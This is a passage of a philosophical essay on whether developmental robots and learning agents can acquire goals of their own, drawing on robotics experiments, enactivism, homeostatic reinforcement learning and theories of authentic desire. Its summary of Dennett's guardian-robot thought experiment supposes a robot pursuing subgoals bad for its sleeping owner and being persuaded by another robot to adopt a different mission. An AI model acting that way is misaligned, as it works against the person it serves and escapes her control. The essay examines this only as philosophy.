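The designers decided less in the AIBO experiment than in the iCub experiment. If they had removed the toy for biting, the AIBO would presumably have skipped that phase and moved on to something else it could learn, whereas the iCub's program would still have waited for good control of the gaze before releasing the arms. But the AIBO's designers did choose the mat, the toys and the three kinds of movement. Some of the order in which the robot learned may have come from differences in difficulty among the toys.

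The AIBO's interest in each activity was also temporary. Once it could predict the result of biting the toy, it had no reason to bite again. This experiment therefore adds little to what *CURIOUS* showed about goals. It does show that a robot can go through stages that no designer planned.

### Goals learned from other people

A curious robot may find other agents especially interesting, because they respond to what it does. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, put such a robot among some objects that communicated and others that didn't. It explored the silent objects first and later turned to vocal exchanges, although it had no specific drive to communicate. Oudeyer and Kaplan suggest that children may discover communication in a similar way, through play.

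The linguist Jordan Zlatev gave social interaction a larger role. In 2001 he argued that a robot would need intentionality to use language meaningfully, and that there was no good reason to think only living things could have intentionality. He thought a robot might acquire it if its body, social interactions and development resembled a human's. His account relies on *epigenesis*, the principle that at every point in development, new structure arises from existing structure and interaction.

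Zlatev described three stages. In the *episodic* stage, a child deals mainly with the physical world and may learn, for example, that a spoon clatters when she drops it. In the *mimetic* stage, interaction with people becomes central, and she can imitate someone stirring a cup or hold out the spoon to show that she wants more. In the *symbolic* stage, she can use the word "spoon", even when no spoon is in sight. Zlatev thought each transition brought a change in kind, and that a robot might go through the same stages.

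If Zlatev is right, a robot whose engineers add skills one by one has not developed in the sense that matters. Rodney Brooks's group at MIT began building the humanoid robot Cog in 1993, using infant development and social interaction as guides. Cog learned to point at things partly by building on eye movements it had learned earlier, but engineers wrote other abilities, such as finding faces, as separate programs. Adding such programs in the order in which infants acquire the abilities would imitate only the timing of development, because on Zlatev's principle a robot's earlier abilities and its interactions have to produce the later ones.

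Epigenesis explains how a robot might come to mean something, but we need more detail to explain how it could acquire a goal from somebody else. One way is imitation. A toddler who sees her father wipe crumbs off a table may copy only his arm movement, repeating it at a clean table. If she instead picks up a different cloth and wipes up the crumbs, she has copied his goal, and only this kind of imitation gives her a new goal.

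Naming can help too. When people call different things "ball", a child can learn to treat them alike, and can then want a ball when none is in the room. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that deaf children without access to a full sign language, and children neglected in Romanian orphanages, had more difficulty with abstract thought and with imagining situations. This fits the idea that language helps people form goals, although the children in the orphanages lacked much more than language.

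### Teachable agents

Sigaud and colleagues want robots that choose their own goals but that ordinary people can also teach. They see a tension between these aims, because an agent that decided everything itself, without regard for anyone's needs, would be useless, perhaps dangerous, and impossible to teach. They therefore settle for a weaker kind of autonomy, in which an autotelic agent remains open to influence.

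A teacher could change which of its possible goals such an agent tends to choose, as when a parent praises a child for building towers. She could also change which goals it can represent, for example by showing it what a bridge is when it has only known towers. This gives the agent more goals to choose from, even if the teacher doesn't care whether it ever builds a bridge.

Sigaud and colleagues distinguish direct instruction, free play and *guided play*. In direct instruction, a tutor sets the goals step by step. In guided play, the tutor helps a child make more of what she is already doing. Turing's machine, which starts its homework when the teacher enters an order, receives direct instruction, while autotelic agents mostly play alone. Guided play, which they say may be the most effective for children, had no counterpart in AI research when they wrote.

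The order of free play and teaching may matter. Sigaud and colleagues describe research in which some children played freely with a toy before an adult joined in, while others watched the adult before playing. Playing first allowed children to build motivations of their own, which a tutor could later guide. In a classic study of children building with blocks, tutors drew the child into the task, kept her working towards the chosen goal and stopped her from giving up in frustration. Much of this guidance is persuading a child to pursue the tutor's goal instead of her own.

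A child may later adopt a tutor's goal as her own. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first meet many kinds of thinking in conversation and later do them alone. A father says "big one at the bottom" while his daughter stacks blocks. Some months later she says it aloud to herself, and eventually she only thinks it. Sigaud and colleagues note that children also seem to internalise their tutors' judgements. A girl who asks herself whether her father would call a tower finished has taken over a standard for success, which is more than a rule about blocks. If she uses such standards to decide what is worth building, she has acquired a *new standard for adopting goals*, and none of the curious robots acquired one.

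### IMAGINE and its successors

In 2020, Colas and colleagues built IMAGINE, a program that used language to set itself new goals. It controlled a simulated arm in a small world of animals, plants, furniture, food and water. A simulated partner described in simple English what the arm had just achieved, and the program stored these descriptions as possible goals. It also learned from them its own test of success, a test of whether a given sentence was true of what had happened.

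The program then made up sentences by swapping words. Suppose the partner has said "grasp cow", "grasp cactus" and "grow cow". The first two differ in only one word, so the program treats "cow" and "cactus" as interchangeable and produces "grow cactus", a goal nobody has given it. It can try to achieve this goal because its policy and its test both take a sentence as input and have already been used on sentences about growing and, separately, on sentences about cactuses.

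In this world animals grow if they get food or water, but plants grow only with water. An agent that had grown animals but never a plant at first tried both food and water on plants. By practicing goals it had imagined, it learned to bring them water. It used the results of its actions to correct a guess it had made from language, which it could not have done if it had pursued only the goals its partner described. Imagining goals also made it explore more and handle new instructions better.

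The designers supplied IMAGINE's swapping rule, which can also produce nonsense such as "grow lamp", and the program could not go beyond its partner's vocabulary. Still, "grow cactus" is a better candidate for an acquired goal than a spot on a table that an agent picks from a ready-made set of coordinates, because its content depends on which sentences the agent heard. An agent with a different partner could have imagined different goals. But IMAGINE did not keep the goal for any purpose of its own. It pursued the goal for one attempt at a time, as the arm in *CURIOUS* did.

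Later systems added other features of childhood. DECSTR first played alone with blocks, setting itself arrangements to build, and only later learned to connect sentences with those arrangements. A single sentence could then suggest several arrangements, all of which it could already attempt. This resembles the children who played before the adult joined in. However, the designers had given it the relations it used to describe the blocks, such as one being close to or above another.

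GANGSTR also worked with blocks, but it had a partner who suggested goals slightly beyond its ability. When it failed, it could practise the same goal later by itself. With only a few suggestions, it learned to build stacks of five blocks, which it had not managed alone. It kept practising its teacher's goals after the teacher had left, much as a child might keep trying to whistle because her grandfather showed her how. But the designers wrote the rule that made GANGSTR go back to failed suggestions, so its persistence isn't evidence that it had come to value the stacks themselves.

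Sigaud and colleagues score all three systems against a checklist drawn from how children learn. They credit GANGSTR and its teaching method with modelling the tutor and internalising what the tutor offers, but not with proficient language learning. IMAGINE and DECSTR have the beginnings of language learning but don't internalise anything. None of the three recognises when someone is trying to teach it, or learns by watching others. So none of them combines language with internalisation, which is what makes inner speech possible in Vygotsky's account.

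In 2023 Colas and others replaced the partner with a large language model in an agent called LMA3. The model described what the agent had done in a text-based kitchen, proposed new goals and judged whether the agent had achieved them. The agent learned a wide variety of skills without any hand-written goals. The language model was a much richer source of goals than IMAGINE's swapping rule, but using it moved the judging back outside the learner, whereas IMAGINE's agent had learned for itself what counted as growing a plant.

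### A robot without a childhood

If engineers loaded an experienced iCub's memory into a new one, the new robot would skip the developmental stages but behave just like the original, as the copied robot did. If stages are important for having goals, the new robot should lack something, but it is hard to say what goal it would lack.

Law and colleagues transferred arm movements from the simulator to the physical iCub. The physical robot reached for objects without ever going through the stage of swiping wildly at them. For a skill, at least, a robot seems to need only the result of a stage and does not have to go through it.

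In practice, engineers may be able to load such a state only because some robot, real or simulated, developed it, since nobody knows how to write out the contents of a well-developed memory by hand. Even so, the state may not depend on that development afterward, just as an arch stands once builders remove the wooden frame they needed to put it up. Zlatev's principle doesn't show that development is necessary, because he argues only that a robot could come to mean things by developing as people do.

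History matters more clearly to whether a goal was designed or acquired. If engineers wrote the state by hand so that the robot would stack blocks, stacking is a designed goal. If they instead copied the state from a robot that had come to stack blocks through play, nobody specified the goal. Two identical robots could therefore pursue the same goal, designed in one and acquired in the other. On some theories of content, a state written by hand would not even be about blocks.

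Goals that come from teachers are a harder case. Suppose Ana asks a robot to finish a tower before she comes back, and it works on the tower because she asked. A second robot has the same memory and also believes it is doing what Ana asked, but she never asked it anything. The two will be equally persistent. If both are told the truth about their pasts, the first has no reason to stop, but the second may well stop building. Both had the same goal and the same reason for it, but only the first robot's reason was based on a request Ana had actually made.

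A more practical argument for stages is that different histories rarely lead to the same state. The iCub's time in the simulated womb changed which arm positions it learned, and children who play first may bring different motivations to a lesson. To test whether this extends to a robot's goals, researchers could train one iCub in stages and another with every joint free until both could reach for objects equally well, then leave each alone with the same toys and record what it tried to do. If the two robots chose differently, the researchers could swap the robots' memories. If the preferences moved with the memories, that would show that stages had shaped the first robot's goals, and that a robot could have those goals without going through the stages.

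## Whether goals need a body that can fail

Supporters of the *enactive approach*, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind back to the way living things keep themselves alive, think an infant can have goals of her own because her body must keep taking in food and rebuilding its tissues, or she dies. They think a robot such as the iCub cannot have such goals, because nothing similar is at stake for it. An iCub is not harmed if it never stacks another block, and it can be left in a cupboard for a year and switched on again unchanged. If this view is right, no amount of staging or teaching will give a robot goals of its own until it has an existence that it can lose.

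### From staying alive to having goals

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a torpedo that steers towards its target has no purpose, even though it can sense and move, because hitting or missing makes no difference to the torpedo itself. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) quotes his reasoning that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

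The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo applied this idea to robots. He argued that a robot needs a loop between its sensors and motors if anything is to have meaning for it, but that the loop is not enough. Froese and Ziemke then turned the idea into requirements for designers. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps producing itself.
2. It therefore has something at stake, and events are good or bad for it depending on whether they help it to continue.
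3. Events can matter to a system only if it has something at stake in this sense.
4. A system has goals of its own only if some events matter to it.
5. Today's robots go on existing whether or not they do anything, so they have nothing at stake.

It follows that a robot's goals are goals only for the people who build and use it.

Enactivists use *autonomy* in a stricter sense than engineers, who call a robot autonomous if it works without supervision. For enactivists, an autonomous system consists of processes that depend on one another to continue and that together set the system apart from its surroundings. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane stops the chemicals from drifting away. The cell is also *precarious*, because it would fall apart if this activity stopped, unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything.

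Di Paolo noticed that if autonomy is the only standard, everything that doesn't destroy the cell is equally good for it. To treat thin food as worse than rich food, the cell must also detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and act to move away from them. He called this ability *adaptivity*. A system with both autonomy and adaptivity is capable of what enactivists call *sense-making*, which means evaluating what it encounters by how that affects its own survival. Sugar in a pond, for example, is good only for an organism that needs it, such as a bacterium.

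Froese and Ziemke hold that sense-making requires both properties, though they expect to find further requirements. They use this argument against the example of a robot that another researcher gave two inputs labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but they think saying that the robot wants to drink is at best a metaphor. For the same reason, they reject designed value systems in general, which would include the one that made Darwin VII collect striped blocks.

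Most of the dispute is about premises 2 and 3. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and it would go out if the wax stopped melting, yet few people would say that a draught matters to the flame. Enactivists can reply that a flame doesn't build a boundary around itself or do anything to avoid going out. That is a good reply, but it means accepting that being precarious gives a system a stake in something only if the system is also organised in the right way.

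Premise 3 can also be doubted for a different reason. Suppose a doctor made a woman's body indestructible and left her mind as it was. She would no longer need to eat or look out for traffic, but it is hard to believe that her daughter's happiness would immediately stop mattering to her. An enactivist could say that she still cares because she was once mortal. However, Froese and Ziemke want to identify living systems by their present organisation, not their history, so they cannot easily give this answer. They admit in a footnote that their conclusion does not follow by strict logic, and ask readers to judge it by how well it fits the rest of their theory.

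### Reward as the meeting of a need

Other researchers have tried to build needs into learning machines. They start from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined it with reinforcement learning. Their agent has a set point *s*ᵢ for each bodily variable and a present level *h*ᵢ. Its *drive*, *D*, measures how far its whole body is from the set points:

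*D* = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

reward = *D* before the outcome − *D* after the outcome

The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises. If food is the only variable and both numbers are 1, the drive is just the distance from the set point. With a set point of 10, two units of food then have these values:

| Food level before | Food level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
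|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The same meal can therefore be a reward, a punishment or neither. But a robot that earns a point for every red object is rewarded as much for the hundredth as for the first.

This simple version has a flaw: the meal is worth 2 at both level 6 and level 2, even though the agent is much hungrier at level 2. Keramati and Gutkin correct this by making *n* larger than *m* and *m* larger than 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for example, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance, so the meal is worth 12 at level 6 and 28 at level 2. Other needs also affect the meal's value, so if the agent at level 6 is also 4 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 6.

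Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that seeks this kind of reward will keep its body stable, provided that later rewards count for less. Without that condition, an agent could nearly starve before eating and still earn the same total reward. For example, with *n* and *m* back at 1, an agent at level 6 that immediately eats four units earns 4 and stays at the set point. A second agent that starts at the same level but first sinks to level 2 loses 4, then earns 8 by eating eight units, so its total is also 4. If a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, the second agent's total falls to −4 + 7.2 = 3.2, less than the first agent's 4.

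An agent of this kind can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days as the animals learned to respond to the signal. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming itself in advance kept it closer to its set point.

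Among the four ways of acquiring a goal, warming up in advance is a *new means*, and a homeostatic agent that plans could also form *new subgoals*, such as reaching a place with food. But learning does not change the set points. In a simulation they are also just numbers, and a food level of 0 has no effect on the agent unless a programmer gives it one. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) extends the theory to continuous time, which brings the agent closer to a real body, but somebody still chose the variable that represents the need.

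### Robots with something to lose

Di Paolo tried to make a robot's stability part of how its controller worked. He used an evolutionary algorithm to produce simulated robots that moved towards lights while keeping the activity of each artificial neuron within a middle range. Whenever a neuron's activity left that range, its incoming connections changed until the activity returned.

He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, a change that had never occurred during their evolution. At first they turned away from the lights. This pushed their neurons out of range, so the connections began to change, and some robots eventually went back to approaching the lights. People who wear goggles that distort their vision adapt in a similar way.

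The robots recovered a goal after a disturbance that nobody had prepared them for, which a thermostat cannot do. But Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between stable neurons and successful behaviour is largely arbitrary. A robot's neurons could return to their stable range while the robot was still fleeing the light. The range also came from outside the robot, and a robot whose neurons left it continued to exist.

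EcoBot-II, a robot that Melhuish and colleagues built, comes closer to having a metabolism because microbes in its fuel cells power it by digesting food. But if the food runs out, the robot just stops, and it is still the same robot. Froese and Ziemke suggest that if such a robot could find all its own food, its foraging would keep the microbes alive, and the microbes would power its foraging. The precarious system would then be the whole cycle, which would end if either half failed, and the robot's metal body would be only part of it.

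In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can tear, with sensors throughout, so that a robot could detect threats to its body and act to keep itself within safe limits. Engineers usually protect robots by making them tougher. Man and Damasio thought a vulnerable robot might have something like feelings and come to care about what it does, but they did not report building one. A tear in its skin would be real damage, unlike a low number in a simulation, but the robot would still not produce itself as a cell does.

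The systems that do produce themselves are much simpler. Ikegami and Suzuki simulated a cell on a grid. It made its membrane from surrounding particles, and the membrane kept breaking and mending. When there were more particles on one side, the cell drifted towards them, because its membrane broke and mended more often on the opposite side. Ikegami and Suzuki had not programmed it to move towards particles. Froese and Ziemke regard this as a minimal model of how a system's goals could be its own.

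"Goals" seems too strong a word for what this cell has. If the particles began to damage it, the membrane would presumably keep breaking and mending in the same way and carry the cell towards them. The cell therefore fails the same test as the thermostat with the rewired heater. Froese and Ziemke recognise that the cell cannot regulate its own movement, and when they wrote, nobody had made an artificial system that both produced itself and regulated its own movement. They add that enactivists disagree about whether a simulation of a self-producing system produces itself.

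### Needs that people choose and goals that kill

Even if a simulated need is just another designed variable, a physical robot can fail in ways that don't depend on anyone's rules. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that the robot must stay on the left half, but crossing the middle would matter only to the experimenter. They are right about the middle, but falling off the edge could break the robot even if no one had made a rule against it.

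The same distinction applies to hunger. Suppose two robots run Keramati and Gutkin's program. In the first, the food level is the charge in its battery. The second draws its power from the mains through a cable, and its food level is a counter that falls every minute and rises when the robot visits a charger. The two behave alike, but only the first will stop working if it doesn't recharge.

Froese and Ziemke would say that even the first robot only has to wait for someone to recharge it. But engineers could store everything it learns in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. A flat battery would then erase a year of development, and recharging would bring back the body but not the robot that had developed in it. If its owner kept a copy of the memory, an enactivist could insist that the copy was a different individual, like a twin, and that the original robot could still be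 lost. On that view, though, a learning machine can become precarious because someone chose a cheaper type of memory, and it would be surprising if that choice decided whether anything mattered to the machine.

The enactive argument also has to explain goals that are bad for survival. Smokers keep smoking even though they know the risks, hunger strikers refuse food on purpose, and Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. Bich (2024) criticizes and revises the view that living systems aim primarily to maintain the conditions of their own existence. In *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, McGann complains that enactivists base purpose on self-production without offering an account of goals that also covers social and cultural activities.

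Homeostatic reinforcement learning can explain some harmful behaviour as a mistake about needs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use a food's taste and smell to estimate how far it will meet their needs, and that very tasty food can therefore lead them to overeat. Researchers have modelled cocaine addiction in the same framework. But this explanation does not fit a hunger striker, who has not misjudged how much good a meal would do her. An enactivist's best reply is that a being must be precarious to have any goals, even though many of its goals do nothing to keep it alive. This weaker claim fits the smoker and the hunger striker, but it does not explain where their particular goals come from.

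A third objection is that the makers of a vulnerable robot would have chosen its vulnerabilities, so its needs would really be theirs. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. If a surgeon removes a patient's pancreas, the patient will need insulin for the rest of her life. The surgeon caused that need, but it is hers, and she will die if it isn't met. Froese and Ziemke could answer that the patient was already keeping herself alive before the operation, whereas a robot has no existence of its own that an unmet need could threaten. They want designers to create only the conditions in which an agent can form itself, and they call this the hard problem of enactive AI.

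### Habits that keep themselves going

The woman whose body cannot fail could still lose a skill. If she played the cello and stopped practising, her playing would get worse and eventually disappear. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) use this kind of fragility to argue that patterns of action can set standards of success and failure, as the survival of the body does.

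Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a river that deepens its bed, which then guides more water along the same course. The more often someone performs a habit, the stronger it gets. This is not enough to give a habit goals, since a muddy track also deepens with use, and Barandiaran and Rama say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. They think what matters is a web of habits that support one another. For example, a cellist's practice keeps her good enough for her orchestra, rehearsals give her a reason to practise, and she sees her friends there. Giving up practice would be bad for this way of life even if it did her body no harm.

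On this account, a goal shapes behaviour as a hollow in a surface shapes the path of a ball. But Barandiaran and Rama recognise that a goal must be more than the state where an agent ends up. If every end state were a goal, nobody could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They therefore require that reaching a goal changes the surface, so that the agent moves on to something else, and that each goal belongs to a larger arrangement of goals. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in her favourite glass. She needs both the drink and the glass, but she can get the drink from the fridge, a shop or a café. If she can't get it from any of them, she has to find another way to enjoy the party.

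Barandiaran and Rama then set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour:

- It has to begin, at least gradually, in a way that depends on the goal.
- While it is going on, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and try another route if something blocks the first.
- The way it ends must depend on the result. After a success, the agent moves on to whatever the goal was for. After a failure, it tries again in a suitable way or gives up, and this affects what it does next.

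A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle for ever fails the third requirement.

Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a mistake that infants make between about eight and twelve months. An adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A again. Barandiaran and Rama think that the infant does have the goal of getting the toy, but that the habit of going to A conflicts with it. Their evidence is that infants change direction if someone moves the hiding place while they are on their way, look to other people after searching in the wrong place, and find the toy at B after some further trials. They found little published research on what infants do immediately after the mistake if nobody restarts the task.

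This account explains smoking better than an account based on metabolism. A smoker's cigarettes may be part of her breaks at work, her evenings out and her friendships, so smoking can support her way of life while it damages her lungs. Hunger strikes are still hard for it to explain, because a hunger strike that ends in death also ends all the striker's habits.

Barandiaran and Rama do not credit ordinary artefacts with purposes of their own, because designers or users assign those purposes. But their reasons concern how behaviour is organised, and a robot can have habits without a metabolism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese discuss the enactive proposal to build artificial agents with self-sustaining patterns of action that can ground values and norms in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022). In 2014, Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran had simulated a robot that became more likely to repeat what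 it had done before in similar circumstances, and some of its patterns of movement sustained themselves.

To acquire goals of its own, a learning robot would first need habits that it could lose. The star robot could not lose its interest, so nothing it did was necessary to maintain that interest. The arm in *CURIOUS* comes closer, since it goes back to practising a skill it is losing. However, its program treats each skill separately and would restore a useless one just as readily. The robot would also need habits that depend on one another, and it would have to be able to act to protect them when it was at risk of losing them.

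Even then, we could ask why it should matter to the robot whether its habits survive. The muddy tracks in a network bring traffic to one another, but it doesn't matter to them whether they stay open. Barandiaran and Rama can answer that an agent finds a way round an obstacle, whereas tracks do nothing when a tree falls across them. The best evidence is therefore how the robot responds to trouble, which researchers could test without settling whether it feels anything.

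Suppose the tea robot begins to make tea because its makers reward it. Over a year it develops other habits, such as washing the cups, keeping the kettle full and going to the living room at four o'clock. Its makers then remove the reward and give the robot time to learn that it has gone. The robot might still make tea because its other habits keep leading it to do so. To test whether making tea has become a *new final goal*, the makers could move the cups to a different cupboard. If the robot keeps opening the empty cupboard, it has only the habit. If it looks for the cups and carries on making tea, even when its built-in rewards favour something else, there is good reason to think it has that goal, although it could never starve.

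## Whose goals they are if the learning rule was designed

Suppose the tea robot looks for the cups and carries on making tea after its reward has gone. A sceptic could accept that it now has a new final goal and still deny that the goal is its own. The robot's makers chose the reward it started from and the rule by which it learned, so whatever it wants now, it wants because of them. This is Lovelace's objection applied to learning machines, and we can set it out as an argument from design:

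1. The designers choose a system's innate value signals and its learning rule.
2. These, together with the environment, settle which goals the system develops.
3. Goals settled in this way belong to the designers.
4. So no designed system acquires goals of its own.

In *Machine Psychodynamics*, the roboticist Buller (2006) raised a similar objection to robots whose designers simply define certain states as pleasant. He wrote that such pleasure is "still their designer's desire". He proposed a pleasure signal that responds to changes in tension. When some tension in the robot drops sharply, the signal rises and then slowly fades. In his example, a robot has two tentacles, and tension builds in a tentacle when an obstacle bends it. The robot moves at random until the tentacle springs free. The resulting pleasure strengthens whatever produced the last movement, so the robot learns to avoid obstacles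 without an explicit reward for avoiding them.

However, Buller also wrote the rule that connects pleasure with tension, so by the third premise, the robot's desire to avoid obstacles is still Buller's. A designer cannot avoid this conclusion by making the built-in signal less direct, because a designed system must start with some signal or rule that somebody chose.

### Where a goal comes from and who has it

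The first premise is true of most robots, although designers sometimes choose a learning rule only indirectly. Di Paolo, for example, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the controllers for his light-seeking robots. He still chose the algorithm and its measure of success, so a defender of the argument can extend the premise to such cases.

The second premise is true only because it includes the environment. Suppose two households buy the same model of robot. In one, a neighbour's cat comes to the back door every morning, and the robot starts putting out food for it. In the other, no cat comes, and the robot starts sorting the recycling. The designers made the same choices for both robots, so those choices cannot explain why their goals differ. The designers supplied only part of what determined each goal. If supplying part were enough to make a goal theirs, the first robot's goal would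 also belong to the neighbour, since it would not have developed without her cat.

According to the third premise, where a goal came from determines whose goal it is. Suppose a woman loves chess because her father taught her to play and praised her when she won. He is a large part of why she loves chess, but the love is hers. She gets up early to study openings, and she may keep doing so after he loses interest in the game. Similarly, the makers of the star robot had no particular interest in looking at stars. They wanted a robot that would develop some new interest, which is a different goal.

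Aristotle's philosophy also supports the third premise. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which contain the source of their characteristic changes, and artefacts, which do not. An acorn grows into an oak because of what it is. A bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and it is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment, even if the systems modify themselves.

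A learning robot does not fit this distinction well. When it takes up sorting the recycling, it changes because of its learning program, which is part of what makes it that kind of robot. An Aristotelian can correctly reply that engineers put the program there, but this only repeats that the source of the change came from someone else. Fourie also allows that training, users and the circumstances of use can combine by chance to produce behaviour that the imposed ends do not require. It would be hard to say who had imposed a goal that arose in that way.

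### A robot built to guard a sleeper

Dennett devised a thought experiment about a machine that has a clear owner and great independence. Someone wants to experience life in the 25th century, and the only way to keep her body alive that long is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. Her grandchildren will die long before then, and she cannot rely on later descendants to take an interest in her. She therefore has to build something that will protect the capsule and supply it with energy for about four hundred years.

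She could build a fixed installation in a place with plenty of water and sunlight, but it could not move if someone wanted to build a motorway there. Or she could put the capsule inside a giant robot that could avoid danger and look for new sources of energy. Dennett compared the first solution to plants and the second to animals.

The robot is much harder to design. Its owner will be asleep, so it has to make its own plans as conditions change. It must recognise energy sources and anticipate threats. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for energy, water and lubricants, and judge when an alliance would be worthwhile. Dennett thought that such a robot would need to monitor its own internal states closely, and that it could probably report and interpret them.

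The owner gives the robot the single ultimate goal of preserving her. The robot derives other goals from it by assessing its situation. Some of these may keep the robot busy for a century, and they may also be bad for its sleeping owner. Dennett suggests that another robot might persuade this one to put some other mission first, or even to destroy itself.

If that happened, the third premise would imply, oddly, that the robot's goal was its designer's, even though the robot was working against everything she wanted. We do not usually say that a convert's religion belongs to the missionary, so a sceptic could not easily reply that the goal now belongs to the robot that did the persuading.

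Dennett then argued that people are in the same position as the robot. He used the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Like the sleeper, genes cannot look after themselves, so they benefit from being in bodies that find food and avoid danger. Some of these bodies have brains that can make plans, which need not be good for the genes. A couple may decide to have no children and spend their lives restoring old boats. If the robot's goals belong to the sleeper because it exists for her benefit, then by the same reasoning the couple's goals should belong to their genes.

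Dennett compared us with the robot and concluded that our intentionality is as derived as the robot's. If we apply the same comparison to goals, the conclusion is more welcome, because the couple's plan to restore boats is clearly their own. A system can therefore have goals of its own even if it exists because it benefits something else.

An obvious reply is that neither genes nor natural selection can want or plan anything, whereas the sleeper knew what she wanted and built the robot to provide it. So the robot's goals could belong to someone else, but the couple's could not. Dennett acknowledged this difference, but answered that natural selection can still favour a design for one reason and not another, even though nothing represents the reason. This may explain how a heart can have a function, but it does not fully answer the reply, because it does not show who else could own the couple's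 goals.

The reply also has a weakness, because it makes the ownership of a goal depend on what someone intended before the system existed. Suppose scientists discovered that an alien engineer had written the human genome to produce creatures that love their children. Parents would learn something surprising about where their love came from, but it is hard to believe the discovery would show that the love was not theirs.

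### Endorsement and history

Philosophers have long discussed what makes a desire a person's own, and we can test their answers on two imaginary robots. Vera can predict in detail how a robot will develop. She wants someone to look after her rose garden, so she chooses initial settings that she has worked out will make a robot raised in her house devoted to roses within three years. Tom chooses the same settings by rolling dice, and his robot goes to an identical house. Both robots develop in the same way and become devoted to roses. Vera's robot has a designed goal because she specified it in advance, whereas Tom's robot acquired its goal.

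In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is a person's own if they identify with it. For example, two people might be addicted to the same drug. One hates his craving and wants to act on his wish to stay clean instead. The other is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he wants to act on. In Frankfurt's view, it does not matter how either came to have the craving.

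The star robot cannot meet this condition because it has no preferences about its own interests. But suppose the rose robots can review their goals, and each prefers to stay devoted to roses. Frankfurt's test then gives the same result for both, since the robots are alike inside and only their designers' thoughts differ.

But a designer could produce the endorsement as well as the desire. The philosopher Alfred Mele made a similar point with a story about two equally talented professors. Ann works on philosophy for twelve hours every day and enjoys almost all of it. Beth, after years of careful reflection, prefers a broader life. Their dean tries to persuade Beth to be more like Ann, fails, and secretly hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now loves the long hours, and when she reflects on her new values, she approves of them as fully as Ann does. Mele holds that Ann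 is autonomous and Beth is not, although they no longer differ psychologically in any relevant way. On this kind of account, autonomy depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's account of authentic values to machines in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). In Mele's account, a value is not authentically an agent's own if the agent was compelled to have it and did not arrange the compulsion. A value is compelled if the agent cannot shed it, even indirectly. Mele extends this to an agent whom a devil creates with such values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could build a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on its values. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible for its actions, because of how it got these capacities.

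Hakli and Mäkelä argue that every robot needs some objective to begin with, such as a reward function to maximise, because without one it would do nothing, not even learn. In their view, the robot cannot shed this objective, which guides everything it learns later. They conclude that it does not matter whether a robot learns or follows a complete program, because in both cases its actions stem from something it was compelled to have.

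Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a story about a soldier's son. His tyrannical father passes on his values, and the son becomes a mercenary. After some years of killing he grows uneasy, questions what he is doing, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing the same. Such a robot would have to be able to say something like "I used to work in a factory, but I got bored and now I do maths."

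The story shows what it would mean to shed a value, but it does not separate people from robots as clearly as Hakli and Mäkelä suggest. The mercenary presumably could not have shed his aversion to pain or his need for company, and he may have needed both to become uneasy about killing. Like the devil's creature, infants have such drives before they have any control over their minds. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the deciding factor is the kind of process that gave an agent its character, and that engineering is the wrong kind. But they also say that compulsion does not require an agent who compels, and if so, evolution can compel people just as engineers compel robots.

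Much depends on what it means for an action to be *rooted* in a compelled value. If it means only that the value played a part in the action's history, a woman's loyalty to her friends is suspect, because it developed from an attachment to her parents that she did not choose. List points out that a judge who enforces a contract does not ask whether the signer controlled everything that formed her character. If courts required such control, nobody would be legally responsible for anything.

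Alternatively, an action may be rooted in a value only if the value still motivates it. This reading fits people better, but it also means that some robots' actions can stop being rooted in their reward. If the tea robot still makes tea after learning that its reward has gone, the reward no longer motivates it. The same conclusion again applies to both rose robots, because they started with the same objective and neither chose it. Vera's intentions don't affect whether her robot can lose its devotion to roses.

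### A person designed for one act

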